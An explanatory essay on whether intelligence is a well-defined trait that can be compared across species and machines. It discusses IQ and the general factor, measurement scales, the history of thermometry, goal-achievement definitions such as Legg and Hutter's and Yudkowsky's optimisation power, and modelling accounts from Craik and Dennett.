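# Is Intelligence a Well-Defined Trait That Can Be Compared Across Species and Possible Minds?

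## What would make intelligence a well-defined trait?

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested for it in humans since the early twentieth century, biologists look for it in other animals, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines for some seventy years. All three groups often speak of more or less intelligence, as if a person, a raven and a program could each have some amount of a single trait. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a trait exists.

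Most people will hesitate to rank the intelligence of an octopus that unscrews a jar to reach a crab, a crow that bends a wire into a hook, a two-year-old who learns new words every day, and a chess program that beats every human player. The hesitation could have several causes. Perhaps the word "intelligent" is too unclear to settle the order. Perhaps its meaning is clear, but nobody knows how to measure intelligence. Perhaps good measurements are possible, but of several different abilities that don't fit on a single scale. Or perhaps a single scale works for familiar creatures but fails for a new kind of mind, such as a chess program.

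People often confuse these problems, though any one of them can arise without the others. The number of grains of sand on Earth is well defined, but nobody can count them. A magazine can score cities for "liveability" to one decimal place without much idea of what liveability is. Height and weight are both easy to measure, yet no fact settles whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short heavy one. Shoe sizes rank human feet but don't work for hooves. So a psychologist who shows that IQ tests give stable scores has established something about measurement in humans, but hasn't answered the other questions.

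### What the tests test

One quick way to give a word a clear meaning is an operational definition, which specifies a procedure for detecting or measuring the thing defined. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every known gauge broke down, so he had reason to wonder what a concept means when no instrument can measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his answer was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

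Four years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had taken much the same line in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), writing that "intelligence is what the tests test". In context the sentence is more careful than it sounds, though psychology teachers still hold it up as silly. Boring started from the observations that people differ a great deal in how well they do on a given test, and that their scores change little when they try again. A second test puts the same people in roughly the same order. Children improve until about fourteen on average, but tend to keep their rank among their peers. Something stable lies behind these results, and Boring proposed to define measurable intelligence as only that until further observation justified a wider definition.

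Defining intelligence by a test is a reasonable place to start with humans, but it doesn't help with a crow. *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, by the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), describes a Stanford-Binet test item that required twelve-year-olds to define three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. A crow would score zero, as would a brilliant adult who spoke only Finnish, and both scores would show only a lack of English. The experimenter can give the crow another task, but if the test defines intelligence, a different test measures a different thing.

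Boring saw this himself. Researchers of his time tested animals with mazes and puzzle-boxes, but he would not count either as a test of intelligence, in his sense, until somebody showed that performance on it correlated with the common element in the other tests. The condition is hard to meet. A study might find that people who learn mazes quickly also have large vocabularies, but that would be a fact about people. Nobody can give crows a vocabulary test to see whether the same holds for them.

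Bridgman had run into the same problem with length. We measure a goalpost with a ruler, the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, and the distance to a remote star through a long chain of inference. He thought these were, strictly, different concepts, and that scientists may use one name for them only if the procedures give the same numbers wherever more than one can be used. Rulers and light beams pass that check, but there is so far no comparable check for vocabulary tests and mazes that covers both humans and crows.

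Critics of operational definitions also objected that if a test defines a trait, the test is valid by convention, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it is a good one. But people do ask this about IQ tests, and the question makes sense to them, so they must mean something more by "intelligence" than a score. The next generation of psychologists accepted the point and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, came to treat operational definitions as provisional research tools. Boring's own proposal was similar.

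### Scores, populations and the general factor

IQ scores depend on the people used to build the test. Lippmann described how a tester guesses at puzzles that might call for intelligence, tries them on a mixed group of children, and keeps a puzzle for the twelve-year-old level if, say, sixty percent of the twelve-year-olds and twenty percent of the eleven-year-olds can solve it. As he put it, "The children whom the tester is studying select his tests." A child's "mental age" comes from the levels she can pass. The original intelligence quotient was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests have dropped the ratio and compare a person with others of the same age, with the average set at 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Under either method, the score shows how a person performs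 relative to others. If everybody became better at the puzzles overnight, the testers would recalibrate and the average would be 100 again.

People began misreading mental age early on. The US Army's tests in the First World War put the average adult's mental age at about fourteen, where less thorough studies had suggested sixteen, and newspaper readers were alarmed to be "a nation of fourteen-year-olds". Boring replied that in height they were a nation of twenty-year-olds. The figure of fourteen marks the age at which scores stop rising and doesn't measure how much of any trait an adult has.

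Many psychologists were persuaded that one thing lay behind the various mental tests because scores on them are correlated. People who do better than average on a vocabulary test tend to do better than average at arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes, and on practically every other mental test that psychologists have tried. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of these positive correlations. Boring explained them by supposing that each test draws partly on a common factor and partly on some special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out when a tester adds up many different tests. He compared the common factor to power and special abilities to machines, which need power to run. Because power shows itself only through some machine, he thought a test of pure intelligence was impossible.

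The correlations alone do not establish that *g* is a supply of something in the head, as the comparison suggests. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) describes two ways to interpret *g*. It could be a common cause, perhaps some property of the brain, that raises or lowers all the scores together. Or it could be an index, like the Dow Jones average, which summarizes share prices but does not cause economic growth. The mutualism model provides a mechanism for the index interpretation. In this model, memory, spatial ability, language and other skills strengthen one another as a child develops, which makes them all positively correlated without any common cause. If human minds grow this way, then looking for the gene or brain area for *g* is like looking for the organ of health, and choosing which tests to include in the index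 is a practical matter. The paper suggests that, on an extended version of the model, the index might even include the number of books a person owns.

Under both readings, *g* describes how the members of a population differ. A correlation requires many individuals who vary, so it can't be calculated from a single agent (anything that takes in information and acts, whether animal, person or program). If all humans were clones with identical upbringings, their test scores would differ only by chance. The correlations would vanish and there would be no *g*, but everyone could still think perfectly well. Similarly, in a fleet of identical vans, journey times might differ almost entirely because of how heavily each van is loaded. Load would be the fleet's general factor, but it wouldn't explain why a van can move at all or help compare a van with a boat. Researchers have also looked for general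 factors within animal species, but even if mice and humans each have one, it doesn't follow that a mouse and a human can be placed on a common scale.

### Kinds of ordering

Even if there is something to measure, how much the numbers mean depends on the kind of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives examples. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, is ordinal. A higher number means a harder mineral, but the size of the gap between two numbers means nothing. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in temperature. Its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Comparisons like "twice as hot" require a ratio scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin for temperature or kilograms for mass.

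An IQ score encodes a person's position in a population, so IQ points, unlike degrees Celsius, may not be equal units. The step from 100 to 110 may not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 140. Calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person requires a ratio scale, which no intelligence test supplies.

A partial ordering is weaker than any of these, because it ranks some pairs and not others. If one suitcase fits inside another, it is smaller, but a long flat case and a short deep one may each be too big in one dimension to fit inside the other. Cristian Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024) gives a classroom example in criticising the psychologist Joel Michell, who takes mathematical ability to be a collection of capacities to solve problems. If it is, a student who can solve twelve problems out of twenty may be able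 to solve some that a classmate who can solve fifteen cannot. Neither student then has more ability than the other, and their abilities are not equal either. Better tests would not settle the ranking, because there is no further fact about who has more ability. The teacher can still rank the students by counting correct answers, but only by deciding that every problem is worth the same.

Much of the puzzle about the four agents may have this form. An adult can do nearly everything a toddler can do and much more, so that pair has a clear order. The crow and the chess program share almost no abilities, so that pair may have none. Many comparisons of intelligence could have definite answers while many others have none. This possibility is easy to overlook if we consider only the views that all minds can be ranked on a single scale or that the word "intelligence" is meaningless.

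### How temperature became a quantity

Vague comparisons can become measurements, and people on all sides of this debate cite temperature as an example. For most of history, people had only "hot" and "cold". In the 1590s Galileo revived an ancient device, the thermoscope, in which a column of water moves as trapped air warms or cools. It also responded to air pressure, a problem that Ferdinando II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, fixed in 1654 by using sealed tubes of alcohol. The instruments still had no agreed standards. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) lists some of the reference points that makers used, including the melting point of butter, a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory and the hottest day in Florence. One thermometer from 1754 has eighteen scales so that its owner could convert between them.

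The concept of temperature itself changed along the way. In *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, Travis Norsen (2010) points out that how warm something feels depends on several factors. After a winter night outside, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood at the same temperature. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. Norsen argues that observations like these let people identify temperature as one ingredient of felt warmth, which they could not have done by touch alone.

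Reliable temperature standards were hard to establish. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, José Luis Granados Mateo's summary of the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from some water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. The boiling point of water was a usable standard only under carefully specified conditions. A worse problem was that mercury and alcohol thermometers set to agree at freezing and boiling disagreed in between. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly required a thermometer that was already trusted. In the 1840s Henri Regnault avoided this circularity by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass drifted more than 5 degrees apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers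 filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 of a degree. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that does not depend on any particular substance, and later physicists tied temperature to the average energy of moving particles. It is open to argument when temperature went from a mere ordering to a quantity. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (Sherry, 2011) credits Joseph Black's work around 1760, well before Thomson.

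Intelligence today is in some ways like felt warmth in 1600, before thermometers separated temperature from the effects of texture and wind. A test score mixes intelligence, whatever it is, with eyesight, dexterity, motivation and familiarity with tests, and researchers would have to separate these. They would also need fixed points that do not move with the population. The average twelve-year-old's performance can shift between populations, much as the temperature of the hottest day in Florence varies from year to year. They would need a check like Regnault's for thermometers, showing that a battery of tasks based on smell and another based on sight rank the same dogs the same way and agree on how dogs compare with people. Finally, they would need a theory that defines intelligence without reference to any one species or test, as Thomson's scale defines temperature without reference to mercury.

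This may not work. As Larroulet Philippi quotes him, Michell warns that "it does not follow that all concepts admitting degrees are quantitative" just because temperature turned out to be. Larroulet Philippi thinks this warning doesn't prove that abilities can't be quantitative. Michell treats an ability as a collection of separate capacities, but scientists may instead postulate it as a cause of test performance, and such a cause could be a quantity. Anyone who postulates one, however, has to make claims about it that are precise enough to be shown false.

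Larroulet Philippi's model is the measurement of earthquakes, which he considers closer to the human sciences than thermometry is. Before 1935, seismologists graded an earthquake by a mixture of its effects, from general panic to fallen plaster. Charles Richter proposed that each earthquake has a single magnitude, which determines the size of the trace on one kind of seismometer once distance and other influences are allowed for. He could check whether stations in different places assigned the same earthquake the same magnitude, and whether the ratio between the traces of two earthquakes was the same at every distance. For a mental ability, the parallel check is whether easy and hard questions yield the same estimate of a person's ability. The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability makes such checks possible, but Larroulet Philippi finds work of this kind rare in the human sciences.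 Richter's first scale applied only to Southern California, and attempts to extend it exposed problems that the local data had hidden. Extending a measure of human ability to octopuses would probably expose similar problems.

### Seventy definitions and five requirements

A theory of intelligence has to start from some idea of what the word covers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who pioneered intelligence testing, identified intelligence with judgement or good sense. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time".

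Legg and Hutter concede that no definition of intelligence is objectively correct, but they find three recurring ideas in the definitions they collected. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment (whatever the agent acts on and gets information from). It relates to the agent's success at some goal. It also depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these ideas by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

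The definitions do overlap, but their common core leaves out the parts that would make it hard to compare species. Howard Gardner's definition refers to problems and products that some culture values, and Anne Anastasi's refers to what a person needs to get on within a particular culture. Anastasi also denied that intelligence is a single ability. Even a shared definition doesn't settle what kind of scale to use, because two people who both accept "success across many environments" can disagree about which environments count and how much.

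In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) asks what a notion of intelligence must be like to be useful to all the sciences that employ it. He lists five requirements. The notion should not favour one species in advance, as a definition built around language or chess would. It should not favour evolved systems over designed ones, or the reverse. It should leave open what mechanism produces intelligence, since quite different structures might do so. It should make its own contribution to scientific explanation, rather than being another name for cognition or rationality. And it should stay reasonably close to how scientists already use the word.

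These demands conflict slightly, because much existing usage is centred on humans. Coelho Mollo's solution is to look only at behaviour. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in many different circumstances), flexible (changing suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed, and adaptive (improved by past experience). He offers this as a working guide with fuzzy boundaries, not a strict definition. A well-known objection to behavioural accounts is that a machine could behave sensibly without being intelligent, by looking up every response in a gigantic table. He answers that no such machine could exist, and that a working guide need not handle contrived cases. He also favours a threshold for intelligence, because if every system that processes information counted as slightly intelligent, the word would add nothing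 to "cognitive". Bacteria and plants may still turn out to meet that threshold.

This account excludes the chess program from the ranking. Coelho Mollo argues that Deep Blue and AlphaGo choose winning moves rationally but are not intelligent, because they do nothing else. The octopus, the crow and the toddler would all plausibly qualify. But generality and flexibility both come in degrees, and he gives no rule for weighing one against the other. If the crow were more flexible and the octopus more general, his account would leave them unranked.

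## Is intelligence the ability to achieve goals?

Coelho Mollo counts pursuing goals as one of several marks of intelligent behaviour. Goal-achievement definitions are simpler and treat success at goals as the whole of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

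Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments, which rules out an agent that is good at only one thing. McCarthy counts only the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, which rules out success that comes from physical strength. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) called intelligence the "domain-independent part" of the ability to achieve goals.

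The case for the definition is that it mentions no species, sense organ or material, so it doesn't rule out an octopus, a program or an alien from the start. Definitions based on human abilities are harder to apply to other kinds of minds. McCarthy's example is digit span, the ability to repeat a string of digits after hearing it. In children it correlates well with other intellectual abilities, perhaps because it reflects how much information a child can work with at once. But even the cheapest computer can repeat a very long string, and nobody considers it highly intelligent for that.

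Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by treating reasoning, planning and abstract thought as means. These abilities count indirectly, because an agent that lacks one of them will usually fail at something. But the definition doesn't list them, and an agent may get the same results from capacities that humans don't have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, adds a practical reason to define intelligence by results in *What is Intelligence?*, which sets out its working definition. People mostly care about how well a system performs, for instance whether it could replace a worker, and they can observe this without settling how the system works or whether it is conscious.

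McCarthy was more cautious. He said there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent. His own definition depends on knowing this, because otherwise nobody can tell which part of an agent's success is computational.

### Money and muscle

Agents achieve goals for many reasons besides intelligence. An elephant can clear a fallen tree from a path and a crow can't, because the elephant is stronger. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve many more goals in many more environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent.

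His solution, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to divide an agent's ability to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. If two generals can win the same battle, but one needs only half as many troops, that general gets the higher score. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes a similar definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time.

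Dividing success by resources gives odd results if taken literally. Someone who inherits a fortune and leaves it in the bank hasn't become less intelligent, so the denominator has to count only the resources she uses. Even then, spending twice as much rarely doubles success. A hospital that cures nearly all its patients might have to double its budget to cure the last few. Its ratio would fall by almost half, even though its doctors' decisions were no worse.

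Adding up the resources is also difficult, because time, money, muscle and calories have no common unit. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposes that something is a resource for an agent only if spending it means giving up something else the agent wants. On that view, what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals. For example, a banknote is a resource for a shopkeeper, but a crow might use it only to line its nest.

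It is also unclear where the agent ends and its resources begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The same question arises for a calculator, and even for a brain. If the measure counts brain tissue as a resource, a honeybee, whose brain is about the size of a sesame seed, might score higher than a human. If it doesn't, the measure fails to adjust for the advantage of a big brain.

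Where possible, it is better to avoid the division by giving everyone the same resources. Chess players start with the same pieces and the same time on the clock, so neither can win by starting with more. This is harder to do across species, because an experimenter can't give an elephant and a crow the same body.

### Luck

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player answers yes, she gets the note. If she answers no, the questioner keeps it. He then points to the next note and asks again. An intelligent player may try both answers a few times, but by the thirteenth note she will have settled on yes. She doesn't know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

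Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is a matter of choosing the actions most likely to lead to success, rather than succeeding on a given occasion. It therefore depends on expected success, which is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Poker players judge each other in much the same way, by results over thousands of hands rather than by who won the last one.

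To an onlooker who knows about the gun, "no" is the better answer at the thirteenth note. The player doesn't know about it, and she deserves credit for saying "yes" only because most games that begin by rewarding "yes" don't end like this one. Legg and Hutter's formal measure reflects this by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so that betting on the simplest pattern succeeds on average. Their reply to the problem of luck therefore works only once somebody has decided which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

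### Bacteria and the choice of goals

Somebody also has to choose the goals, and even survival and reproduction, which every living species manages, are questionable choices. Legg and Hutter point out that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They raise this while discussing how to check whether an intelligence test works. Psychologists can compare a child's IQ score with her later results at school, but it is much less clear what would count as later success for a rat.

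One reply is that survival is a single goal, and that bacteria would fail at most others. This reply works only if the tester may choose the goals. If each agent is judged by its own goals, an agent with a few easy ones will do very well, and a hermit who wants little and has it may count as more intelligent than a composer who falls short of her ambitions. The psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition, one of the ten from which Legg and Hutter derive theirs, has this weakness because it defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, within your own society and culture.

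Legg and Hutter set an agent's goals from outside. An experimenter can't explain a task to a dog, but she can give it food when it opens a box or finds its way through a maze. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get treats, but in a broader sense it is whatever the experimenter chooses to reward. Legg and Hutter extend this to all agents by supposing that the environment sends the agent a numerical reward, which the agent tries to maximize. They acknowledge a drawback of this method, which is that an animal may fail either because it can't solve the problem or because it never worked out what the problem was.

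In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) instead treats intelligence as a property of all systems, even purely physical ones, and counts both goals imposed by the need to survive and goals a system defines for itself. He sorts systems into classes by how they pursue their goals, but stresses that the classes do not rank performance, because each system is adapted to its own conditions. If each system is measured against its own goals, the definition covers more kinds of system but no longer provides a way to tell which is more intelligent.

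### Does a thermostat have a goal?

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It may have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, or it may be only a switch. Sutton raised this problem for McCarthy's definition in a 2016 essay, which Andy Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*.

Sutton's answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can predict what an object will do from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. On Sutton's view, a system has a goal if an observer can understand it more usefully in terms of its outcomes than in terms of its mechanism. Someone who lives in the house does well to think of the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, because she can then predict what will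 happen if she opens a window. A technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring. They don't disagree, because for Sutton having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer.

Yudkowsky proposes a stricter test in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Talk of goals is useful when we can't predict the steps but can predict the result. The owner of a homing pigeon can't predict which way it will turn when a hawk appears, but she can predict where it will be by evening. A coin that always lands heads doesn't meet this test, because saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. As Yudkowsky notes, the test also depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people from the workings of their brains and so not need to credit them with goals.

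Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that every system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, for example, achieves the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Researchers who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. Any behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that every outcome is worth zero to the agent, because then no action is a mistake. To get a more informative answer, the researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame" made up of such choices, which they call arbitrary.

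"Arbitrary" is too strong. An observer needs some principle, but some principles may be better than others, and the paper suggests that researchers might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two drivers can agree on who is faster if they both measure against the road. Observers comparing intelligence similarly need to agree on a frame. If one thinks that a crow wants food and another thinks that it wants to explore, they will score the same flight differently, even if they agree on every movement the crow made.

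Counting thermostats as intelligent does little harm in practice, because a thermostat can pursue only one goal in one kind of environment, and any definition that requires breadth will rank it near the bottom. MIRI approvingly quotes the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition that covered everything from thermostats to the most sophisticated computers and from insects to Einstein. Coelho Mollo, who prefers a threshold, would exclude thermostats.

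### Optimisation power

An observer who is willing to attribute goals can also try to measure how well an agent achieves them. Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, is based on how small a target the agent hits. The observer lists the possible outcomes and ranks them by the agent's preferences. She then takes all the outcomes that are at least as good for the agent as the one it brought about, and adds up the probabilities that they would have had without its efforts. If the total is *p*, the optimisation power in bits is

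log₂(1/*p*).

If all outcomes were equally probable and only one in 1,024 is as good as the one the agent brought about, the agent has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each further bit halves the target, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

For example, ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. Suppose a monkey gets into the room and leaves all ten switches on. If the monkey wanted as many on as possible, it has exerted 10 bits. Had it left one switch off, eleven settings would have been at least as good as the result, and the figure would have been about 6.5 bits. But the score for turning on all ten also depends on what the observer assumes:

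| What the observer assumes | Probability of a result at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey wants as many switches on as possible | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| It cares only that the first switch is on | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| It wants as many switches off as possible | Certain | 0 bits |
| It wants them on, but there were also 1,024 equally probable ways to break the panel | 1 in 2,048 | 11 bits |
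| It wants them on, but each switch had a 90% chance of coming on anyway | About 35% | 1.5 bits |

The monkey does the same thing in every row, but its score changes with the preferences the observer attributes to it, the outcomes she considers possible, and the probabilities she assigns to them.

The probabilities may be the hardest of these to settle. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, interprets them as beliefs about what would happen if the agent didn't act, or if it took some default action. If the monkey had done nothing, all the switches would have stayed off, so the probability of finding them all on would be zero and the formula would give the monkey an infinite score. If the default is to push switches at random, its score is 10 bits, and nothing about the monkey shows which default is right.

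An observer who invents preferences after the event can produce almost any score she likes. Thirty coin tosses always give some sequence, and an agent who wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming an agent improve the observer's predictions. She uses some of her evidence to infer what the agent wants and how powerful it is, and must then predict the rest better than she could have without assuming an agent. For example, if she infers that the monkey wants the switches on, her guess was good if it turns them on again whenever somebody turns them off.

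A commenter on the essay pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an agent. Suppose we know that any agent that might be involved would exert at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits then suggests that no agent was involved, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

Optimisation power also doesn't measure effort. A monkey that can see the switches needs ten pushes to turn them all on. A monkey in the dark, trying settings at random until a bell rings, would need about a thousand attempts on average. Both exert 10 bits. Another reader compared an optimiser that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. The second task seems to take more ability, but the scores are the same if the summit is an equally small part of both landscapes. Yudkowsky replied that a problem that takes one mind little effort may stump another, and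 that measuring how impressive a solution is would require something more complicated. He doesn't expect anybody to calculate exact optimisation powers for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to approximate.

### Bees and beavers

When the economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits of optimisation an agent exerts in an arbitrary domain. For example, very few arrangements of a lump of wax hold honey as well as a comb does, so a bee that helps build one exerts many bits of optimisation, but it is not necessarily very intelligent.

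In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Even if she is no better than the bee at working wax, she can apply what she learned in one domain to a new one. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to hit small targets in many domains using few resources.

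Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. If the rules changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

It is hard to say what counts as one domain. Bees shape wax, find flowers and keep their hives at a steady temperature, which could be three domains or one domain, running a hive. The choice of domains can also favour one kind of agent. Muehlhauser remarked in 2011 that Watson, an IBM program that had beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be helpless if dropped in a lake. Most people would be nearly as helpless in the middle of the Atlantic, where a jellyfish could survive.

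Muehlhauser doesn't mind if the definition differs from what his readers mean by "intelligence". He offers it as a replacement for the word, so that people can stop arguing about definitions and discuss facts. That is reasonable, but a replacement can't show that people already meant something definite when they ranked humans above chimpanzees and chimpanzees above mice.

### Which goals, environments and resources?

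MIRI concedes that its version of the definition is still vague. In a footnote, it describes how to make the definition more precise by choosing standard ranges of preferences and environments, penalising the use of resources, and giving more weight to what matters to people. People care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about whether it can achieve its goals in the solar system than inside a black hole. These weights make sense for an organisation that worries about the effects of AI, but they are less suitable for comparing species, because the score would partly reflect how much an agent's abilities matter to humans. For example, a dog's ability to follow a week-old scent would count for little unless people needed it for something, such as finding a missing person.

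Time is another resource that the tester has to weigh. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can deal with more problems now, but the child may learn faster. A test that requires immediate success mostly measures experience, and with unlimited time even blind trial and error may work. They settle on the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. The tester must still decide how much a slow start should count against an agent that does better in the end.

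If one agent is better than another at every goal, it ranks higher however the goals are weighted. But few real pairs of agents are like this. Even a toddler can beat an adult at hiding in a small cupboard, though only a very strange set of weights would rank the toddler higher overall.

The definition also doesn't specify how an agent must achieve its goals. A homing pigeon and a person with a map may both get home, but perhaps only the person has considered other routes.

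## Does intelligence require modelling possible scenarios?

A person planning a walk home with a map can notice that a route crosses a river where there is no bridge, and reject it before setting out. A pigeon might simply fly in whatever direction feels right. Under the goal-achievement definition, the two are equally intelligent if they succeed equally often in the same range of situations. Under the modelling definition, the difference in how they choose a route is essential, because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by representing possible courses of events and choosing actions based on them.

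The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in nearly this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it). Broader versions of the definition also count inherited instincts as models, since a bird that flies south in autumn acts as if it had predicted the winter. Almost every animal would qualify as intelligent under those versions. The narrower version, which requires the individual agent to represent possibilities and choose between them, is more useful for distinguishing intelligent agents from others.

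### Small-scale models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early account of thinking as modelling in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. She translates the bridge and the train into symbols, such as numbers for the weight of the train and the strength of the girders, reasons from these symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the real bridge.

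For Craik, a model is a physical system that works in the same way as the thing it represents, in the respects that matter at the time, though it need not look similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, added up oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide. Craik suggested that the brain might do something comparable. The sense organs turn outside events into patterns of nerve activity, these patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives with little effort and avoid a danger before meeting it, just as the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a small model in a tank.

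The tide predictor also shows why the modelling definition has to mention choice. The machine predicts tides better than most sailors, but it does not use its predictions to choose what to do. A sailor who consults it to decide when to leave harbour is acting based on a possible future.

Daniel Dennett distinguished agents by how they find solutions to their problems. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe his four kinds of creature, which are easiest to compare when they all face the same problem, such as a frozen pond:

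- A Darwinian creature has inborn solutions. It keeps off the ice if its ancestors survived by doing so.
- A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error. It walks onto the ice and, if it survives the soaking, avoids ice in future.
- A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests plans in its head. It foresees that the ice may break and walks round.
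- A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also has tools for thinking, above all language. It reads the warning sign.

Cross and colleagues expect the boundaries to blur in real animals, and one animal can use several of these methods. If intelligence requires modelling possible scenarios, the Popperian creature is the first that counts as intelligent.

### The playground slide

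Legg and Hutter give a small example of a problem that rewards looking ahead. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide, and in each cycle of the game it can rest or climb. Resting earns a small reward at once. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding earns sixteen times as much as resting would have earned in that cycle. All the rewards halve from one cycle to the next, which keeps the total finite. In cycle *k*, resting earns 2^(−*k*−4) and sliding earns 2^(−*k*). The first two cycles can go as follows:

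| Plan | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, then rest again | 1/32 | 1/64 | about 0.047 |
| Rest, then climb | 1/32 | 0 | about 0.031 |
| Climb, then slide down | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

A short-sighted agent looks only at the next reward. Resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns 0, so it rests, and it rests again in the next cycle for the same reason. An agent that looks two cycles ahead compares the totals and climbs. Over the whole game, always resting earns 1/16, while climbing whenever possible earns 1/3.

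Legg and Hutter describe two simpler learners before the agent that climbs the slide. The first keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. It usually takes the action with the best average reward, but tries a random action one time in ten. The second learner's table covers the last two actions, so it can discover, for example, that a game rewards alternating between up and down. Both climb the slide only by accident. The third agent climbs it with about the least planning an agent can do. It uses its table to estimate the next two rewards, assuming it will make the best choice available at the second step.

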